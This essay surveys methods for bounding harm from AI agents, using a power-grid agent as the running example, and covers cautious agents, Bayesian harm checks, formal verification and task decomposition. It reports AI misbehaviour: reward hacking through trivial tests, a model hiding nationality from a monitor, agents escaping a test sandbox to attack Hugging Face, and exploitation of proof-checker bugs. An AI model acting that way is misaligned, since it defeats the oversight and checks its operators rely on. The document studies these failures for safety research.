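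Caution limits the agent most on problems without precedent. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, and a doomsday model exists for each. Rebuilding a national grid would also be unprecedented, and it takes about as few words to describe as a blackout does. An agent cautious enough to avoid the first blackout would therefore probably refuse to complete the first rebuild. More data would not make it more willing, because nothing can refute the doomsday model until the event happens. The mentor would have to take the decisive steps, which the operator wanted the agent to take.

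The agent can still act, because most of the details that make an ordinary action new take a long description. Disconnecting a particular line at 3:05 on a particular afternoon is new, but a doomsday model that singles out that moment has a tiny prior, so it usually stays outside the set. As β approaches 1, more of these models enter the set and the agent has less freedom to act.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to favour the better one. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are at least 99% likely to be real. But the performance results hold only in the long run,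 with no limit on how long that takes, so a project could end before they apply.

### Checking each action against the most alarming theory

Another approach leaves planning to an ordinary agent and adds a separate check that can reject its actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea by imagining a committee. Each member has a theory of the world that fits all the evidence, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot be higher.

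Some theories are more plausible than others, and for any action, some far-fetched theory predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank theories by posterior probability and keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all the theories ranked at or above it. The check then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories they keep. An invented example shows how much the result depends on α.

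| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 2 |

With α = 0.05, the check keeps theories A and B and gives a one in 1,000 chance of harm. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C and gives one in two. The average over all three theories, weighted by posterior, is about one in 200, so the check with α = 0.05 is less cautious than the average, even though it is meant to be cautious. If C is true, the α = 0.05 estimate is too low by a factor of 500.

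The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the reported one, for any action at any time. This follows from how 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory behaves, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a share price that never rises on average. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, investors could expect to make a profit by buying the share and waiting for the rise, which is impossible. The posterior of the true theory therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. As long as it stays above α, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest probability of harm on the list is at least as high as the true one.

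This result does not require independent observations, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. A simpler check uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. It gives a valid limit for independent data, but only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, but any single reward above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

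When α was close to 1, the check rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. At values in between, the check performed about as well as one based on the weighted average, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is so low that the agent does little.

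Even a perfect check on single actions can allow a lot of total risk. In the experiment, one check used the true theory, but the machine still exploded often when the check allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. Twenty-five actions in a row at that limit have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. A grid agent takes about 105,000 actions a year. Adding up the limits on these actions keeps its yearly chance of a blackout below one in 10,000 only if the check rejects any action with a risk above roughly one in a billion. An action would pass only if its risk was below that limit under every theory on the list, so the agent would probably do very little.

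Bengio and colleagues leave several other problems open. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for theories of the whole world, so a trained neural network would have to estimate them. The agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit errors in those estimates. The agent might also interfere with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both on the list, so the check can treat the first attempt to tamper with the records as harmful.

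### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

If a neural network estimates the risk, it might acquire goals of its own in training and could then underestimate a danger to serve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make this unlikely in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their "Scientist AI" contains a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. They call it disinterested because its training gives it no preference about the effects of its answers.

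The first condition on training is that every record in the data be marked either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that somebody said. For example, a claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward enters the data as a statement made by the Flat Earth Society in 2025, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should teach it to explain why people say things, including things that express their goals, without adopting those goals. For the same reason, the Predictor does not start from an existing language model.

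Training must also aim only at the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data. Nothing in the process may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects its answers have on the world. For instance, developers cannot release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often, since a forecast can come true because people acted on it. They may still record what happened and use it as ordinary data in a later training run. The Predictor can also learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

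Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality as a symmetry between futures that the past makes equally likely. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds. A Predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, and they acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection there.

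In use, a separate program withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The main theorem concerns Predictors that remain dangerous despite this check. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its checked answers over the whole period of use would raise the odds of the harm by more than a second limit, compared with never answering. The theorem is

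probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how far their answers are, overall, from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. After training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the share across all groups.

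The theorem is useful only if both factors are small enough, and in practice nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

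Errors in a neural network are unlikely to be independent, however. A Predictor that fails to recognise one subtle form of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in a million had this flaw, R would be at least one in a million. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separate versions of aircraft software. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the case for a tiny R is much weaker without independence. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors in each group, which could show that R is too large but could not by itself show that R is small.

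### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that results from the Predictor's own misalignment. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse of an honest Predictor.

Less obviously, the theorem's limit does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. The theorem defines a dangerous Predictor in terms of the posterior, which may be wrong. Suppose none of the data suggest that generators disconnect one after another when the voltage rises too far. The posterior might then give a low probability of a blackout, and a Predictor that reported this faithfully would count as safe. The theorem therefore limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous by this definition, not the chance of a blackout.

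Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that many answers, each acceptable alone, do not add up to a large risk. Whether that is true is one of the main things an operator wants to know about a large problem. They further assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which it may not be during a power grid fault.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses only fixed data, so a Predictor is not rewarded for changing the future. This removes an incentive, but a network could still acquire goals by accident. They answer that, by their theorem, such a network could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare and which training does not directly favour. This second answer depends on the accuracy of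 the estimates of C and R.

A forecast can also make itself true, as when a prediction that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank. In such cases, several forecasts may each be correct if published. The surrounding program, rather than the Predictor, selects one using written rules that people can inspect, and it may select the forecast that leads to less harm.

Critics might add that a network can hold knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues say their design solves only part of this problem. A second component proposes explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each statement in them. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, which makes it harder to give a false but plausible reason. Knowledge that cannot be expressed in words could still go undetected.

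A simpler result requires no assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would make it. However, this holds only in the limit and still depends on the posterior accounting for the hazards that matter.

The last objection is that useful systems have to act, for example by running experiments or operating equipment. Bengio and colleagues would put the ability to act in separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check each proposed action. That code could also ask an untrusted agent for ideas, so an operator could in principle use the design to run a grid. But the theorem does not cover the safety of the code or the agent, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

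## Proof relative to a model of the world

Making an agent plan cautiously does not establish what its plans will do to a real power grid. To prove anything about those effects, engineers have to describe the grid mathematically. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems around such descriptions. They want developers of powerful AI to show quantitative limits on risk, and they doubt that testing alone can provide strong enough limits.

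### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the danger.

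The AI that makes the plans can remain a black box, because its plans take effect only after the verifier approves them. Melo and colleagues' judge also approves or rejects what a neural network produces. A verifier with a world model can assess a command's consequences as well as the command itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

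| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI-generated models of cause and effect, tested against human ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
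| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
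| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every situation | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

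Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people only have to trust the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

At the highest level for world models, a proof uses no model. An example is a proof that the grid agent never sends a command above 420 kilovolts. This proof holds however the grid behaves, but because it uses no model of the grid, it cannot establish whether a hospital keeps its power.

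### A hospital with two power lines

In an invented example, the operator's specification is that a hospital must have less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing power. Two lines supply the hospital, and either can carry its full load. In the world model, each line fails at random once every 20 years on average, the failures are independent, and repairs take at most eight hours. The agent may also disconnect a line for maintenance or to save energy.

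The hospital loses power only if one line fails while the other is out. A line's chance of failing in any given hour is 1/(20 × 8,760), or about 5.7 in a million. If the agent keeps one line out for H hours a year, that adds a risk of 5.7 × H in a million. The two lines together also fail about 0.1 times a year, and each failure leaves the hospital on one line for up to eight hours. This adds 0.1 × 8 × 5.7, or about 4.6 in a million. Therefore

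yearly risk ≤ (5.7 × H + 4.6) / 1,000,000.

The risk stays within the limit of 100 in a million as long as H is at most 16. The proof covers every plan that never disconnects one line while the other is out and never exceeds 16 hours a year. A filter on the agent's commands can enforce both rules, so nobody has to examine the plans one by one.

When engineers don't know exactly how often the lines fail, they can use a set of world models and require the proof to hold in all of them, which means planning for the worst failure rate in the set.

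| Worst failure rate in the set | Hours a year the agent may disconnect a line |
|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 16 |
| Once in 10 years | 7 |
| Once in 5 years | 1 |
| Once in 4 years | None |

The more uncertain the engineers are, the less the agent may do. In the last row, the lines break the specification even if the agent does nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so that the agent would be responsible only for the risk it adds. But as with impact penalties, this baseline doesn't suit a grid that would fail without its controller.

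Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar approach to human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and in a form that people can understand. The world model lists what people might do without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every possibility. The example already treats the repair crew this way, since they may take any time up to eight hours.

### Proofs for a whole grid

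The hospital's lines are easy to analyse because the model leaves out the rest of the country. On a real grid, a switch far away can overload those lines, and the agent's policy may be a neural network that responds to thousands of measurements. Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible to find an explicit proof that such a network keeps a power grid stable.

It may be easier to find a certificate, which is a mathematical object whose existence implies the property engineers want to prove. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If friction reduces the energy at every step, the ball can never climb out, and engineers can prove this without tracing its path.

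Similar certificates can limit probabilities. Suppose a function B gives each state of the grid a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the hospital has no power. If no permitted action raises the expected score by more than c in one step, then

probability of losing power within N steps ≤ B(s₀) + c × N,

where s₀ is the starting state. If the agent takes 105,000 steps a year and the starting score is 0.00002, then c must be below about 0.8 in a billion for the yearly risk to stay under one in 10,000.

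Finding the certificate B may take an enormous search, but an untrusted AI can do it, because checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one. However, even a safe controller may not have a certificate with a low enough limit.

### Is proof the only path?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a much stronger claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match human experts at any task. Both also contributed to the more cautious paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which presents proof as part of a portfolio of methods and leaves open the possibility of other routes to a quantitative guarantee.

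One alternative, which needs no separate world model, is to extract a readable program from a neural network and prove that the program is correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated method turned what it had learned into Python code. Researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

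The best argument for insisting on proof is that an attacker, or another AI, may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. A proof covers every input in the model, including those the testers would miss. This is a good reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't show that proof is sufficient, because an attacker can look for something the model leaves out.

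Tegmark also argues in the talk that AGI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is illegal. The comparison supports requiring such limits by law, but it undermines the idea that only proof can provide them, since the limits for drugs come from clinical trials.

### What can still go wrong after a correct proof

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety makes a deployed system safe.

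**The verifier accepts only genuine proofs.** The Riemann proof is written in Lean. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, has had errors. Its developers fixed one that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later fixed three more that OpenAI reported after using AI to attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent had used one of these errors to write two different proofs of a false statement. Anyone who can prove a false statement in Lean can prove every statement, including that a dangerous grid agent is safe. Checking a proof with a second, independent program greatly reduces this risk.

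The proof also depends on the mathematical theory being consistent, because an inconsistent theory can prove anything. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so people have to take this assumption partly on trust. It is probably the one an operator needs to worry about least, because mathematicians have studied such theories for a century and every other proof in the theory depends on it too.

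The proof assumes that its definitions mean what people intend. The hospital's specification does not define "losing power", which could mean that both lines are dead, that the backup generator has failed too, or that the voltage is too low for the scanners. The specification also leaves out the nursing home next door. An agent that saves as much energy as the specification allows may harm whatever the specification omits.

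**The model matches the deployed system.** Kang and Kim illustrate this with the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment, and they escaped through a package registry, a server that supplies software. The tests of the environment had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send its own requests. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Even a valid proof that nothing could escape from the environment as modelled would not have stopped the agents from escaping the real one.

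The hospital example could fail in the same way. Suppose a line runs hotter when it carries the hospital's full load, which makes it ten times as likely to fail. An agent that uses its full 16 hours then creates a yearly risk of about one in 1,000, ten times the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on a world model in which the failures are independent, and they are not.

Kang and Kim say that proofs can share every condition except the match between the model and the system. Proofs about a power grid can share less than this, because the operator has to write much of the specification for the particular case. Only the checker and the theory have long been used elsewhere.

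### The case against relying on proof

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail from its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Removing all the software risk would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

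Dickson points out that no engineered system comes with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world, although such a proof would be extremely valuable. Structural engineers model bridges, but their models give estimates rather than guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to support the opposite conclusion. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4%. The two points are compatible, because good models can make a system much safer without proving that it is safe.

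The objection is stronger for harms that involve biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that checks whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine makes it. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus will do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

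Such a simulation would also need accurate data about its starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Human behaviour may be harder still to model. A chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or an email to anyone in the world, so modellers wouldn't know whose reactions to predict. They would also struggle to define harm, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

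Another critic, Hatfield-Dodds (2024, *Formal Verification is Overrated*), likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

### How proponents answer

A reply posted under Dickson's article says that it attacks the most ambitious version of the idea. Building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a synthesiser, along with computers that provably reject anyone without the right password. But they also propose an AI that would verifiably stabilise the climate, so Dickson did not invent the ambitious version. Narrow claims are also limited, because a list of known pathogens offers no protection against a new one, which could be the most dangerous of all.

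Dalrymple and colleagues respond to complexity mainly by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their formula, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof will meet its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid agent that acts every five minutes, an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of about 99.97% for a day but only about 90% for a year. Verifying one day's plans at a time makes each proof easier, but the yearly figure improves only if engineers use each day's measurements to make the model more accurate.

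They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to disaster, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Writing those assumptions down in a world model lets engineers, regulators and the public dispute them. An engineer who read the model of the hospital's lines could ask why it leaves out heat.

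Software can also test the assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares measurements with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two don't match. If one of the hospital's lines got hotter than the model allowed, the monitor could reconnect the other line before the first one failed. This works only if a warning sign appears early enough to act on. In the Iberian blackout, staff did not have enough time.

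Dickson also objects that a buyer who receives a machine and a proof cannot easily know whether the proof describes that machine, which may have hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out. Monitoring cannot fully answer this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to build systems from simple parts that reveal any tampering, and Ammann lists the problem among those that still need research.

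The proponents' argument about estimates is stronger than Dickson's in the case of a power grid. Dickson says that an estimated 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is far less interesting than a guarantee that it will never happen. But a grid operator who already accepts some risk of a power cut could make good use of a reliable limit of one in 10,000 on that risk. Dickson is more convincing about pandemics and manipulation, where nobody has a model good enough to support a useful limit.

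### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple led it when it began in 2024. It aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

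In November 2025 ARIA explained why it had stopped the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on developing specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon provide many of the abilities the programme needed. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs.

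The agency then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and will end in late 2027.

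Its work on physical systems has so far been preparatory. For example, a team studying medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. First-round projects like this one will run to completion, and Ammann hopes to return to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve.

ARIA changed course, but not because anyone had shown that proofs about physical systems are impossible. Still, the change postpones the demonstration that would have answered Dickson best. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. It could keep hackers away from a grid agent's controls, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing a bad plan.

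More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up shared research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They judged that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most capable ("frontier") AI systems will behave, though further work may make such assurances practical.

### When AI writes the proofs

The effort of proving software correct has been one of the main obstacles to verified software, and Ammann says it has historically scaled poorly as systems get larger. But verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people.

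AI has made proofs far more plentiful. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Kang and Kim report that many came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues.

This partly supersedes Dickson's prediction that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence, if at all. He accepted that AI would help prove theorems, and his doubts were mainly about modelling the world and writing specifications. The October papers provide little evidence about either, because proving a mathematical theorem doesn't require modelling a physical system such as a power grid. Even in mathematics, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Kang and Kim note that the review status given in OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs was unchecked.

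Proofs that were easier to produce would still help a grid operator a good deal, because the agent could supply a new one with every plan and engineers could repeat the verification whenever they retrained the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues knew of no effective way to do this in practice. Dalrymple also expects a proof checker to be harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI can exploit a gap in the specification. If the specification protects only hospitals, the agent could satisfy it during a shortage by cutting off homes.

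AI-verified software is at an earlier stage than AI-written mathematics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. Galois, a software company, is developing a benchmark called Metron to measure how well AI reasons formally about code. In a ReversingLabs article, security expert Jeff Williams calls the early results impressive but says they do not show that the industry is close to rebuilding software in general this way. He thinks the hardest part is stating exactly what a program should do.

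Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Her programme is funding tools that show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can audit the work of many agents. Such a tool might show that the proof about the hospital relies on the two lines being independent. Engineers would then have to measure how hot each line gets under full load.

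## Splitting a large problem into parts that people can check

Proof, testing and cautious planning all assume that one agent is given the whole problem. The operator of a national grid could instead stay in charge of the whole problem and give AI systems only parts of it. One system would forecast tomorrow's demand, another would propose a switching plan, a third would look for faults in the plan, and engineers would decide what to carry out. Each part might be small enough to check, but the operator would also need to know their combined effect.

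### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues at book length for this arrangement. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that none of these requires a single agent with open-ended goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A very good translator needs to know a lot about history, psychology and engineering, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. A system can therefore know a lot about the world without making long-range plans of its own.

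Drexler proposes giving large problems to combinations of services. In his sketch of engineering design, one component turns a client's wishes into a specification. Others generate, simulate and score designs, and competing systems criticise the results before people choose. He gives a similar answer to the worry that an agent told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. Cancer research consists of many different tasks, from modelling cells to allocating money, and he finds it hard to imagine developers training one system to do all of them as a single task.

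Drexler acknowledges that no sharp line separates services from agents, and that linked services might start to behave like a risky agent. AI development has also taken a different course, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that his report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. A grid operator's "separate" services could easily be copies of one such model with different instructions. The copy that checks a plan for faults might then have the same blind spots as the copy that wrote it.

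### Training on one step at a time

A single service may still take several steps, and training can teach it to use an early step to rig a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. Instead of the sum of present and later rewards, a system trained with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) learns to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for a step and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

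The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to one point for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and up to one point for passing them. Over ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how often developers would see this cheating in practice.

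In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no real difference to its performance.

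In the third setting, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small board. A camera ended the game when it detected this, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the experiment and confirmed that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. These figures are for a perfect overseer. When a trained model gave the approval instead, the best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

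Approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden use of nationality came back. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, so each step has to be small enough for people to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. Because the system won't learn good plans that people can't understand, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures they consider easier to detect and less dangerous. MONA removes one cause of harmful plans, but it does not give the operator an upper limit on harm.

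### Adding up the parts

To get a bound, the operator needs a number for each part. Suppose a project has 1,000 parts, and each has at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm. Then

chance that any part causes harm ≤ 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1%.

Adding the parts' failure probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one part fails, even if the parts aren't independent, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. If the parts are independent, that chance is 0.995%. If they all share one fault and always fail together, it is one in 100,000, but all 1,000 parts then fail at once.

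By the rule of three, establishing these numbers by testing would take 300,000 trials without a failure for each part, or 300 million in total if all the parts are different. Testing the whole project to the same 1% would take only 300 trials, if the project could be repeated that many times. Splitting helps when the parts are easier to repeat or understand than the whole, or when many of them are the same operation. Each limit also has to hold in the conditions that the other parts create. For example, disconnecting one of the hospital's two lines is safe only while the other is in service.

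The sum covers only harm that lies within a part. For the whole project,

chance of harm ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀ + q,

where q is the chance that the parts cause harm together although each has done its own job properly. Small values of p do nothing to make q small. If engineers tried to limit q by checking parts two at a time, they would have 499,500 pairs, and each pair would need a limit of about one in 50 million to keep the total at 1%. Groups of three would come on top of that.

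*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends handing over a part only if someone can verify its result precisely, and splitting it further if not. This makes each part easier to check, but people must also check how the parts affect each other, and doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Designers can avoid most of this work by isolating the parts so that few pairs can affect each other. This is often possible in software but much harder on a power grid, where a change on one line shifts the current on others.

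Tests of single agents can miss q almost entirely. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups of nine agents that all saw the same number with groups of nine in which each agent saw a different one. Across all the groups, the agents received the same set of prompts in both cases. With the Sol model, they also chose a particular resource almost equally often, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore have shown almost no difference, yet groups with different numbers completed 7.25 of eight jobs on average, and groups with a common number only 5.12.

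The combined effect can also hurt the people the agents serve. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 minutes to 95.

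### When a team does worse than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting directly by comparing one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how much safety each program gave up to save money.

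Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 with the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't infer from one task how well a team will do on another.

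Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the evidence was weaker on the news task.

In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each coder's work, but this did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. So the team needed a member responsible for the whole system, and a large problem may be too big for any person to fill that role.

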